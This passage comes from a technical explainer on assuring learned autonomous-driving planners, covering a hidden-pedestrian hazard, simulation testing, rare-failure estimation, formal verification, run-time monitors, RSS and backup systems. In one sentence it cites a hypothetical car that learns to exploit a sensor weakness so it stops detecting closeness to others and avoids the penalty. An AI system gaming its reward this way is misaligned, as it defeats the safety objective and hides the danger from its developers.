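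*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) proposes testing for this shortcut by giving the planner the same past movements with different goals. A planner that only extends its past path can't reach all the goals. To discourage the shortcut, ChauffeurNet randomly withholds the car's past motion during training, and RAD uses reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes to reward responses to real causes, according to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025). An assessor should still repeat the blank-image test on the finished network.

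Networks can handle rare objects badly because training minimises average error. If a wheelchair user appears in one frame out of 100,000, handling wheelchair users badly barely changes that average. The drop in scores on Fail2Drive's rare routes comes closest to a controlled experiment. In the UniSTPA study, analysts proposed debris as a cause but did not measure its effect.

Training data can also lack situations that are common on the road, because nobody recorded them. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) checked public data sets against nine safety properties from ISO/PAS 8800. For nuScenes, they found explicit evidence of four, including integrity and traceability. They found only partial evidence of completeness and of representativeness, meaning how well the data matches the ODD, and no evidence of independence, which requires a check that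 training and test data don't overlap.

nuScenes contains few turns, which may explain the small SparseDrive's higher collision rate on them, but turns may also be harder. To isolate the effect of missing data, a developer could train two versions of a network, one without night-time pedestrians in its training data, and compare how they perform at night.

### The hidden pedestrian, from loss to evidence

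Suppose a Level 4 car with a SparseDrive-like planner is travelling at 50 km/h toward the parked van. The loss is an injury to a pedestrian. The hazard is a speed at which the car can't stop in time if somebody steps out, and the unsafe action is failing to slow down before the van.

A requirement needs a number. If the car takes t seconds to start braking and then slows at a metres per second squared, it can stop within distance d only if its speed v satisfies

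vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Suppose the reaction time t is 0.5 seconds, the braking deceleration a is 6 m/s², and the pedestrian becomes visible 12 metres ahead. The highest safe speed is just under 34 km/h. At 50 km/h, the car would still be doing about 41 km/h when it reached the pedestrian. The requirement could then read: "Where a parked vehicle hides the edge of the lane, the car shall drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which a person stepping out becomes visible."

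Several causes could lead to the unsafe action, and each needs a requirement and evidence of its own.

| Cause | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No detection box settles on a mostly hidden person | Training data covers every degree of concealment | Counts for each degree, and closed-loop results for each |
| Network expects the person to stay on the kerb, so rescoring leaves the fast path in place | Slowing does not depend on that forecast | Runs in which the person steps out against the forecast |
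| All six candidate paths are too fast | At least one candidate respects the speed limit from the formula | Logs of all candidates on each approach |
| Planner continues at its current speed out of habit | Speed responds to what is on the road | Paired runs with and without the van, from the same starting speed |
| Recorded drivers passed vans without slowing | Training does not reward fast passes | Speeds past vans in the training data and in the planner's own drives |

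SparseDrive's rescoring can't account for a person the network hasn't detected, so a developer could change it to treat the space behind the van as possibly occupied.

The main evidence for the whole requirement is a set of closed-loop runs in which the van, the pedestrian, the light and the timing all vary. A developer needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the car breaks the requirement in fewer than one approach in 1,000. Repeating one scene 3,000 times would not count. The calculation also assumes 12 metres of visibility, so the developer has to measure how far ahead people become visible on the ODD's streets.

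### Where the analysis goes wrong

Analysts can leave hazards out, and a tidy table makes the gaps hard to notice. Kou and colleagues link an "unreasonable driving trajectory" to traffic violations and lost trust, but not to injury. They link one unsafe action, misreading navigation instructions at a complex interchange, only to that hazard. Anyone using their tables to trace the causes of injuries would therefore miss this action, although a car that swerves late for an exit can hurt people.

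Training can also produce hazards that few people would think to list. Salay and colleagues imagine a car that loses reward for driving too close to others and learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer detects how close it is. A developer can't prove that a hazard list is complete, but can record every hazard found in testing that wasn't on it. If new ones keep appearing at the same rate, the list is still far from complete.

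Some UniSTPA requirements don't set a performance level that a test could check. One calls for "high-sensitivity" monitoring without giving a threshold. Another prescribes a design, "temporal attention mechanisms", without saying how well the car must predict lane changes. Part of this difficulty is unavoidable, because nobody can fully specify what counts as a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues suggest partial rules, such as a maximum pedestrian height of nine feet. That rule can catch some false detections, but not a child the system fails to detect.

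A requirement can also be easy to test and still make the system less safe. Abbaspour and colleagues give a sample rule for data sets under which an image of a pedestrian passes if the person is 69.9% hidden and fails at 70.1%. The rule may exclude labels that are mostly guesswork. But if a developer applied it to all the training data, the data set would pass every check even though it gave the network no labelled examples of people almost entirely hidden behind a van.

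Finally, a good detection score doesn't prove that the car will slow down. In some of Li and colleagues' tests on VAD, corrupted camera images made detection much worse and planning slightly better. If detection has so little effect on the plan, improving it may not improve the plan. Evidence for a requirement about speed past a van has to include the car's measured speed past vans.

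## Testing in scenarios and simulation

Checking the requirement for the parked van takes about 3,000 independent runs. Using real pedestrians would be too dangerous, so developers do most of these runs in simulation and a few on a test track with dummies. Simulated runs cost little, but they count as evidence only if the stack behaves in the simulator as it would on the road. To estimate a crash rate from them, the tester also needs to know how often each situation occurs on the road.

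### From one hazard to thousands of runs

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, distinguish three levels of scenario. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario gives each quantity in it a range and a distribution. A concrete scenario has one value for each quantity, and only a concrete scenario can run. The logical scenario for the van might look like this:

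| Parameter | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed 100 metres before the van | 20–50 km/h | Speed limits in the ODD |
| Gap between the van and the car's path | 0.3–1.5 m | Driving logs |
| Pedestrian's speed | 3–15 km/h | Driving logs and crash data |
| Share of the pedestrian visible beforehand | 0–50% | Driving logs |
| Car's distance when the pedestrian steps out | 5–40 m | Crash data and stopping distances |
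| Height and direction of the sun | All daylight values | Location and street directions in the ODD |

Crash data leave out near misses, and driving logs contain few crashes, so a developer needs both. Official test lists are only a starting point. For example, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes a pedestrian who crosses at a walking pace of 5 km/h, but a running child can be twice as fast.

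The tester draws concrete scenarios from these ranges and runs the full stack in each, from camera images to braking, including the controller and any safety filters that will be in the car. The pedestrian should step out when the car comes within a set distance, rather than at a set time. Otherwise, a car that slows slightly may arrive after the pedestrian has crossed, and the run won't test how it responds to someone stepping out.

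Besides counting collisions, tests need to measure the smallest gap to the pedestrian, the moment braking begins and the speed at impact, which show how close each run came to failure. Some collisions are unavoidable by the time the pedestrian appears, but they still count against the stack if the car approached too fast.

### Why the images have to be realistic

A tester can check a modular planner without camera images by entering an object and its position, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". UniAD and SparseDrive plan from learned features, which nobody can write by hand, so the simulator has to produce images for every camera. Any difference between these images and real ones can change the plan.

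Game engines, such as the one CARLA uses, draw images from 3D models that artists built. A tester can place anything anywhere, but the result looks artificial. Reconstruction instead starts from a recorded drive. A common method, Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until images of the cloud match the recording. The method can then show the street from nearby viewpoints.

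*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of image with reality on a 450-metre residential street in Munich. A small end-to-end network steered a research car along the street three times while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The same network then drove through a simulated copy of the street three times with each kind of image.

| | Real street | Reconstructed images | Game-engine images |
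|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of route covered | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Distance between simulated and real paths | – | 2.22 m | – |
| Positions outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | – |
| Average steering jitter | 1.167 rad/s | 0.867 rad/s | – |

The network left the road twice and hit a car once when tested on game-engine images of a street it could drive in reality. A tester relying on those runs would have rejected the network for failures caused by the graphics. Reconstruction removed the false failures, but the car steered more smoothly than on the real street. It was also outside the corridor two-thirds of the time, by half a metre on average, which may be harmless on an empty road but matters beside a van with someone behind it.

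A standard measure of the difference between simulated and real images was 85% lower with reconstruction, but the path was still wrong, so realistic images did not guarantee realistic driving. The experiment was also limited to one street and three runs of each kind, with no moving traffic in the simulation.

Reconstructions get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, because the cameras never recorded the scene from those positions. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes blur, ghosting and missing content. This seriously limits safety tests, which may need the car to swerve. NVIDIA instead uses a video model to generate the camera images from a first frame, a text prompt and a map with boxes for road users. Its images degrade less away from the recorded path, and it can change the weather or add an unusual animal.

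Generated video can become less realistic during a run. Over 20 seconds, a measure of its distance from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. The model also generates video in chunks, and in NVIDIA's closed-loop tests the planner could change its path only every 533 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7.4 metres in that time, more than half the 12-metre distance at which the pedestrian in the earlier example becomes visible.

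NVIDIA's researchers found that four planners ranked in the same order with generated and reconstructed images, and concluded that their simulator was a faithful proxy for the real world. *Instant NuRec* (2026) reports the same agreement for five planners between a fast and a slow method of reconstruction. Both results compare one simulator with another. Three of NVIDIA's four planners were the same model with four, two or one cameras. An unchanged ranking helps a developer choose between planners, but two simulators can produce the same ranking and both give too low a crash rate.

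Other road users also need to behave realistically. In one of the reconstructed-scene tests in *Lao Siji* (2026), they repeat their recorded movements. *AETHER* (2026) notes that simulators rarely model a pedestrian's decision to cross together with their body movement, and that simulated pedestrians respond little or not at all to the car.

### Searching for failures

Most random draws from the ranges produce easy runs, so a search uses the results of earlier runs to choose more dangerous ones. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested two search methods on a commercial stack for self-driving trucks. One used reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of noise that ends in a collision. The other trained a generative model to produce varied failures. Both found collisions during merges and cut-ins,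 where ordinary random simulation found none.

A long list of failures may contain only a few distinct ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set in which only four scenarios were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive. Warner and colleagues grouped their failures by pattern and identified the moments that most influenced the outcome, which is more useful to an engineer than the total number of failures.

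Language models can propose situations that the team hasn't thought of. In Hodge and colleagues' system, one model writes a scenario and a second criticises it. After simulating the scenario, the system either varies it, if it caused problems, or generates a new one. They report that the system found more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods. However, their scenarios consist of obstacles, waypoints and goals, which are much simpler than a street.

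Searches for failures can show that a driving stack can fail, but they don't measure how often it will. They also usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out, so a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none.

### Estimating a one-in-a-million failure

Suppose a stack fails to stop for someone stepping out only when the person is completely hidden until the last step, the person is running, and the sun is low and straight ahead. Each condition holds in one out of 100 such encounters, independently of the others. The stack then fails in one encounter in a million, but the tester doesn't know this yet.

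In plain sampling, the tester simulates encounters at their natural frequencies and counts the failures. If the system fails in one encounter per million, the tester has a 37% chance of finding no failures in a million runs. The relative error of the estimated failure rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so an error of 10% requires 100 failures, or about 100 million runs. At 20 seconds per run, that is 63 years of simulated driving.

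Importance sampling makes the rare conditions common in the test and then corrects for it, as Kruse (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, explains. If f(x) is the probability of scenario x on the road and g(x) its probability in the test, each failing run has the weight f(x)/g(x). The estimated failure probability is

p = (1/N) Σ f(x)/g(x)

where N is the number of runs and the sum covers only those that fail. Suppose the tester raises each of the three conditions from one in 100 to one in two. They now coincide in one run out of eight, and each failing run has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008. In 1,000 runs, the tester can expect 125 failures. The estimate is 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000, which is one in a million. Its relative error is about 8%, and plain sampling would need 143 million runs to match that.

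This works so well because the tester chose the right conditions. Each extra condition that the tester makes equally common, but that doesn't affect the stack, nearly doubles the number of runs required, so ten of them would raise it from 1,000 to nearly a million. Industry practitioners in *From Research to Practice* (2026) named the large number of scenario parameters as a key limitation of methods for estimating rare events.

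Leaving a condition out of the simulation is worse. According to *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025), the test must be able to produce every failing scenario that can occur in reality. For example, a tester who simulates only daylight might estimate one failure per million encounters. If failures at night add another ten per million, the true rate is 11 times the estimate, and no number of daylight runs would reveal the error.

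Subset simulation, which some practitioners already use, reduces the need to guess the conditions in advance. The tester might first find the tenth of runs in which the car passes closest to the person, then generate variations of those, keep the closest tenth again, and so on. Six steps of perhaps 1,000 runs each reach an event with a probability of one in a million. But the method works only if near misses lead toward the failures. If a learned planner either brakes in good time or doesn't respond at all, there may be no near misses to follow.

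### When the frequencies are wrong

All these estimates depend on how common we assume each condition is on the road. If low sun ahead actually occurs in one encounter out of 20, because the main streets in the ODD run east to west, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. The 8% error doesn't include this mistake, and more runs would reduce that error without correcting the mistake.

The estimated failure rate can be wrong even if the frequency of each condition is right, because the conditions may be correlated. For example, children may run home from school on winter afternoons, when the sun is low. If the system fails only when someone is running and the sun is low, an estimate that treats the two conditions as independent uses the overall share of people who run, say one in 100. If one in ten runs when the sun is low, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate.

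The tester also needs to know how often people step out. If someone does so once every ten miles, the stack fails once every 10 million miles. Assuming each failure injures someone, that is about a ninth of the rate at which average American vehicles are involved in injury crashes. If it happens once a mile, the injury rate from this scenario alone is slightly higher than that average.

Driving logs can supply these frequencies, but only after a lot of driving. If a condition occurs in one encounter out of 100, measuring its frequency to within about 10% takes some 10,000 encounters. At one encounter every ten miles, that is 100,000 miles. A combination of conditions that occurs in one encounter out of 1,000 takes a million miles to measure as precisely. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* warns that some studies report failure rates without any evidence that they apply to real traffic.

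### What makes a simulator credible

An approval authority can use simulated results only if it knows where the simulator is accurate. The European Commission's regulation, which has changed since 2022, most recently in March 2026, set out detailed conditions in its original version:

- The manufacturer compares the simulator with reality on measures such as detection rate, time to collision and the start of braking, and justifies the difference it accepts.
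- It states the simulator's assumptions and limits, including the range of each parameter over which it has validated the simulator.
- It stores every version used to produce approval data and can trace each result to a version. It must also be able to repeat runs that include random events exactly.
- It estimates the uncertainty in the results and adds safety margins to allow for it.

A simulated run in which the car stops 1.5 metres short of the pedestrian shouldn't count as a pass if the car's stopping position on the track differs from the simulated one by up to two metres.

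Euro NCAP's *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) provides a good model for these comparisons. The carmaker first submits its virtual results. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, then picks some of the test cases at random and repeats them physically. Because the selection is random, the carmaker can't tune its simulator to a few known cases. If the simulator is wrong in a tenth of all cases, 20 random checks have an 88% chance of including at least one.

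For an end-to-end stack, the comparison between simulation and reality has to include how the car drives. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that three planners had similar open-loop errors on reconstructed and real images, and took this as confirmation that the reconstruction was accurate. But UniAD's error grew much larger when it drove in closed loop, so the open-loop check covered only the easier part of the task. A retrained network may also react to flaws in the reconstructed images that the previous one ignored, so the developer should repeat at least some of the paired runs with each new version.

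The UN rules of June 2026 also require virtual tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News, but some details are unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* reports that a May 2026 workshop on virtual testing for vehicle regulations identified several points that still needed agreement, including uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels. In October 2026, Japan proposed a separate review of end-to-end systems, partly because their behaviour is hard to reproduce, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

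### Proving what happens between test conditions

A network that drives well in clear weather and thick fog may still fail in light fog. Formal verification can address such gaps in testing by calculating the limits of a network's output for a whole set of inputs, including untested ones.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied it to four small end-to-end networks that steered a simulated car in CARLA. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons and used one front camera. They controlled only the steering, while the speed stayed at 20 mph. At points along each route, the researchers took one clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun, from the same position. They then defined all the blends between the two:

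x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The verification method, bound propagation, carries this whole range through the network layer by layer. It produces an interval that is certain to contain every possible steering output, but may be wider than the true range of outputs.

Ghalan and colleagues based the acceptable change in steering on how much room the car had to spare, which they calculated as 0.668 metres on either side. A constant steering error Δδ moves the car sideways by v²T²Δδ/(2L) in T seconds, where v is its speed and L the distance between its axles. They set T to 1.85 seconds, based on when cars began to leave the lane on the simulated highway. This gives a limit of about 0.84 degrees. A network passed if the disturbance could not change its steering, averaged over the whole route, by more than this limit.

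On the highway, all six verdicts matched what happened when the networks drove in the simulator. On a second road, with tighter corners, four of six did. In the other two, a network drove successfully in fog and at night, but the method did not certify it because its steering could exceed the limit if the strength of the fog or darkness varied along the road in a particular way. None of the test drives included that variation.

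On the second road, full fog changed the average steering of a network trained only in clear conditions by 0.69 times the limit, and full low sun changed it by 0.37 times. The network would therefore have passed a test of those two conditions alone. At intermediate strengths, the change reached 1.01 times the limit in fog and 1.87 times in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues interpret this as evidence of failures between the test conditions, but they haven't yet driven the car at those intermediate strengths.

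Another problem with this interpretation is that the measure missed failures under conditions the researchers did test. In full fog and full low sun, the network left its lane even though its average steering change was within the limit. Averaging over the whole route may be one reason, because a drift to the left in one bend can cancel a drift to the right in another.

The method therefore proves only a bound on the average change in steering, at selected points (133 on the second road) and for blends of two images. A half-and-half blend of a clear and a foggy image may not match what a camera records in light fog. The bound is relative to the network's steering in clear conditions, and the proof doesn't show that this steering is right. Whether the car stays in its lane depends on the formula and the fitted value of T, which the proof doesn't cover.

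A full planner is far larger than these networks. UniAD's bird's-eye grid alone holds about 10 million numbers, 100 times the number of neurons in the largest of them. Faster computers might help with size, but describing the inputs is a harder problem. A single number can represent the strength of fog, but nobody has a formula that covers every possible image of a person stepping out from behind a van.

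### Can anyone measure coverage of an open world?

UN Regulation 185, one of the two sets of rules adopted in June 2026, requires developers to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes this passage in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* and welcomes it as a demand for evidence instead of test counts.

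The objection is that a coverage figure always measures the share tested of a list that somebody wrote. Ten values for each of the six parameters in the van's table give a million combinations, and 20 parameters would give 10²⁰, too many to run. Even a test set that included every combination on the list would contain no wheelchair users if nobody had thought to add them. Hodge and colleagues accept that a description of the ODD may not capture every possible scenario.

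The objection is correct, but a developer can estimate how much is missing with a statistical method called Good–Turing estimation, which uses the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once. If 10,000 logged encounters include 30 of these, the chance that the next encounter will be a new kind is about 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. At one encounter every ten miles, the fleet would meet a new kind of event about every 3,300 miles.

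That estimate depends on how finely engineers divide encounters into kinds, and on whether the logs come from the roads and seasons in which the car will drive. It also doesn't show whether the stack can handle new kinds of encounters. But engineers can check the estimate against road data, which they can't do with a percentage calculated from the developer's own list.

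## What takes over the driver's safety role: monitors, backup hardware and remote help

Testing never covers every situation a driving stack will meet. In a supervised car, the driver handles the situations that testing missed, so a driverless car needs a replacement for each of the driver's jobs.

| What the driver did | Replacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judged whether the road and weather suited the system | ODD monitoring and detection of unfamiliar input | A dangerous scene can look familiar |
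| Noticed a dangerous plan | Run-time monitor | It may miss what the planner missed |
| Braked or steered | Simpler fallback controller | Stopping can itself be dangerous |
| Kept control after a breakdown | Second computer, brakes, steering and power supply | One fault can disable both |
| Made sense of odd situations and called for help | Remote staff | Delay, lost connections, too many requests at once |

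Test drivers' reasons for taking over give some idea of which replacements for the driver matter most. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of disengagements, the occasions when automated driving ends during a supervised test. The study attributed 14% of them to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies, in which the system works as designed but can't handle the situation. A second computer or brake circuit helps only with faults, so the car also needs a way to detect that a plan is dangerous.

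### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor repeats the same steps several times a second:

1. The learned planner proposes a path.
2. The monitor tests the path against fixed limits. Guan and colleagues list the drivable area, the speed limit, the route and the time to collision.
3. If the path passes, the car follows it. If it fails, a simpler controller takes over and brakes or keeps to the lane.

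At the parked van, a monitor that rejects the path only after the pedestrian steps out acts too late, because a car at 50 km/h can't stop in the 12 metres available. To prevent the collision, the monitor has to reject the car's speed while the pedestrian is still hidden, so it needs a rule about hidden areas as well as a collision check.

The simplest monitors check the planned path against the planner's own perception of the scene. They can catch a path that runs through a pedestrian only if the network detected the pedestrian. SparseDrive's collision-aware rescoring has the same limitation.

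Hanselaar and colleagues compare designs that give the monitor its own, usually simpler, perception system. Some switch to the fallback only when the monitor's perception indicates that the path is dangerous. Others also switch when the monitor's perception of the scene differs from the main system's, which reveals errors earlier but lets harmless differences stop the car. Another option is to drive only through space that both systems classify as free. If one system detects an object that isn't there (a "ghost"), the car then has fewer paths available but seldom makes an emergency stop.

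When two perception systems disagree, the car can't determine which one is wrong. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a partial solution that compares the outputs of several AI perception models, leaves out any that are inconsistent and combines the rest. A separate perception path without AI serves as a fallback. Hanselaar and colleagues instead propose running several complete driving systems and choosing between their plans. In their simulations, this was at least as safe as the alternatives and interrupted automated driving less often.

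The fallback needs its own evidence that it is safe. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a recovery path has to pass a safety check before the car follows it. If no path passes, the car brakes, and this braking doesn't have to pass the check. Braking is usually sensible on a slow street, but Hanselaar and colleagues point out that a stop in the fast lane of a motorway is not a safe state.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

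Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known set of rules for such monitors. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye from five common-sense rules, which include not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited. The first of these becomes a minimum distance to the car in front:

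d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, d is zero. v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within set limits. The front car brakes at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout its response time and then brakes at b_min.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 6 and 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then about 14 metres. If the gap gets smaller, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder after the response time.

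Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which obeys this rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars travelling in the same or opposite directions. These proofs assume the measured distances and speeds are correct. If the sensors put the front car 16 metres away when it is really 12, the monitor approves a gap that is too short.

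The result also depends on the assumed limits. If the front car could stop instantly, the minimum distance would rise from 14 to 26 metres, and the car behind would obstruct normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, adds that the required responses can be harsh on passengers.

RSS lets a car assume that hidden road users won't move unreasonably fast, so it doesn't guarantee that the car will slow down for the van. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a car need not slow down much beside a parked bus, and they treat a hidden pedestrian who might jump into the road in the same way. A car could therefore comply with RSS and still break the requirement to stop for anyone who steps out. To enforce that requirement, a developer has to assume something stricter, such as a child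 running out at 15 km/h.

### Correcting the path instead of rejecting it

*Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents FusionAssurance, which continuously adjusts a learned planner's path using model predictive control. The controller uses a model of the car's movement to find the steering and acceleration that minimise a total penalty over a short period ahead, and repeats the calculation as the car moves. The penalty rises when the car departs from the planned path, steers or accelerates sharply, or comes close to an obstacle. Closeness to pedestrians and cyclists is penalised more than closeness to cars.

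They tested it on 42 routes in the CARLA simulator, with two ways of processing the lidar data. A higher infraction score means fewer or less serious violations.

| Lidar processing | Controller | Driving score | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Simple | 81.1 | 0.865 |
| Coarse | Predictive, with obstacle penalty | 83.2 | 0.857 |
| Detailed | Simple | 81.4 | 0.840 |
| Detailed | Predictive, without obstacle penalty | 82.6 | 0.844 |
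| Detailed | Predictive, with obstacle penalty | 90.7 | 0.907 |

The full controller added about nine points to the driving score with detailed lidar processing, but only two with coarse processing, which also came with a slightly lower infraction score. We would expect this because the controller uses the network's own obstacle map and can't avoid an obstacle that the map leaves out.

Closeness to an obstacle also only adds to a path's penalty. The controller has hard limits on the car's movement and controls, but none that forbids a collision. In principle, it could choose a path very close to a pedestrian if every alternative had a higher penalty. FusionAssurance may improve a planner's driving, but it isn't an independent check.

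### Detecting unfamiliar input

Other monitors examine the camera images rather than the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists several methods, including one that uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. The network usually rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt images can indicate an unfamiliar scene. The car can then slow down or hand control to the fallback.

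A warning about unfamiliar input helps with some of the driver's judgement about conditions, such as noticing that the fog is too thick. But it detects unfamiliarity rather than danger. A new advertisement on a bus may trigger it, while a parked van on a sunny street won't, even if the planner is about to pass the van too fast.

*Drive the Thoughts* proposes a different check for vision-language-action planners, which compares the planned path with the model's own written description of the manoeuvre. This could catch a mismatch, but if the model has missed a pedestrian, the description and the path may still agree.

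### When the planner and the monitor fail together

Suppose the planner makes 0.001 dangerous errors an hour, or one every 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them. If the monitor's misses are independent of the planner's errors, a dangerous error gets past both once in a million hours:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 per hour

Now suppose that 5% of the planner's errors also defeat the monitor, perhaps because both rely on cameras that face a low sun. Dangerous errors then get through about once in 20,000 hours:

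0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 per hour

That is 50 times as often. Improving the monitor on the other 95% of errors would make almost no difference, because those already get past it only about once in a million hours.

Measuring the shared failures takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of dangerous errors get past the monitor, a developer needs to record about 60 such errors and the monitor must catch them all. At one error every 1,000 hours, that takes 60,000 hours. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 gets past takes 3,000 errors, all caught, and three million hours. Simulation and deliberately inserted faults can produce errors much faster, but those errors are good evidence only if they resemble the ones the planner makes on the road.

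Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe dependence with a number c. The chance that two systems fail together is at most c times the product of their separate failure rates, so c is 1 if they are independent and 50 in the example above. They propose three perception systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses dangers and reports false ones at rates of at most p each, the combined error rate is at most 6cp². The factor of 6 arises because there are three pairs of systems, and each pair can either miss a danger together or report a false one together.

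The target is one error in a billion hours. If c is 1, each system can make each kind of error at most once in about 77,000 hours. If c is 50, the limit is once in about 550,000 hours, so the saving in test data is smaller.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect c to be small because different sensors fail in different ways. For example, a camera may miss an object in bad weather, while lidar may detect an object that isn't there when it rains. This is a reasonable argument about sensors, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't measure c, and systems can share more than sensors. Two networks trained on the same labels could both miss a wheelchair user if the labellers had left wheelchair users out.

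### The cost of needless braking

A monitor that checks ten paths a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe path in a million, the car brakes for no reason about once every 28 hours. If the car also makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours, the monitor intervenes needlessly about 36 times for each time it is needed.

Suppose that one needless stop in 1,000 causes a rear-end crash, and that one uncaught dangerous error in ten ends in a crash. Without the monitor, the car crashes once every 10,000 hours. If the monitor misses 5% of dangerous errors because it shares the driving system's failures, those errors cause a crash once every 200,000 hours. Needless braking causes another every 28,000 hours, so the car crashes about once every 24,000 hours overall. The monitor still more than halves the number of crashes, and rear-end crashes may be less severe, but the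 benefit is much smaller than the 20-fold reduction expected from its detection rate alone.

A cautious monitor can also leave the car stuck, and a monitor that intervenes often may hide a planner's weaknesses. Guan and colleagues want developers to report what triggers the monitor, how often it intervenes, and how those interventions affect progress, comfort and violations.

### Backup computers, brakes and steering

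In most ordinary cars, a driver can still brake and steer by muscle power if the power assistance fails. A driverless car needs a second way to do both, as well as a second computer and a separate power supply to operate the brakes and steering if the main ones fail.

Shinde and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fallback. A fail-safe system stops the car immediately. A fail-degraded system keeps driving within tighter limits, for example until it reaches the hard shoulder. A fail-operational system switches to a backup with no loss of performance. On a motorway, an immediate stop may be the most dangerous choice. A car that takes 15 seconds to reach the shoulder from 120 km/h may travel up to 500 metres after the fault.

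Duplicate hardware protects very well against independent faults. Suppose each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours. If one fails, the chance that the other also fails during those 15 seconds is about one in 24 million. But if 1% of faults disable both computers, perhaps through a shared power cable, the car loses both once in 10 million hours, and these shared faults account for nearly all the remaining risk.

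Two computers running the same network on the same images will also plan the same wrong path. Hanselaar and colleagues note that identical pairs can't detect functional insufficiencies, which were the larger group in the disengagement study. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that voting and other logic for switching between systems can also fail, and that research on driving algorithms usually neglects these failures.

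A planned fallback may also be unavailable on the road. For example, a car that is meant to stop on the hard shoulder needs another option if a lorry is already there. Shinde and colleagues therefore compare the intended fallback with how the car performs in tests in each part of the ODD. For each type of fault, they would record how long the car took to detect it, begin the manoeuvre and reach a stable stop, and where it stopped. If the results fall short of the design in some part of the ODD, the developer has to improve the fallback, gather more evidence or exclude those roads.

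### What remote staff can and can't do

Remote staff can help a car that has already stopped safely, for example by confirming that it may cross a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry. They are too slow to take over the driver's job of braking. Suppose the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the person reacts in 1.5 seconds and the command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the car. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres in those 2 seconds, more than twice the distance at which the pedestrian becomes visible.

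The connection to remote staff can also fail, so the car must be able to stop safely without it. When staff give advice, the car should still check the resulting path, because someone watching a video feed may miss a cyclist beside the car.

A remote help team large enough for a normal day can be too small when many cars need help at once. If each of 1,000 cars needs two minutes of help every ten hours, about three people are busy on average. If all 1,000 need help at the same time, ten people would take more than three hours to get through the requests. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had this problem in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Its cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark junctions that some answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

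A developer can reduce this demand by restricting the ODD. newmobility.news' *Level 4 autonomous driving Maserati gets Belgian highway permit* (2026) reports that Waymo voluntarily took its robotaxis off freeways because they had trouble detecting roadworks.

### The dispute over independent checks

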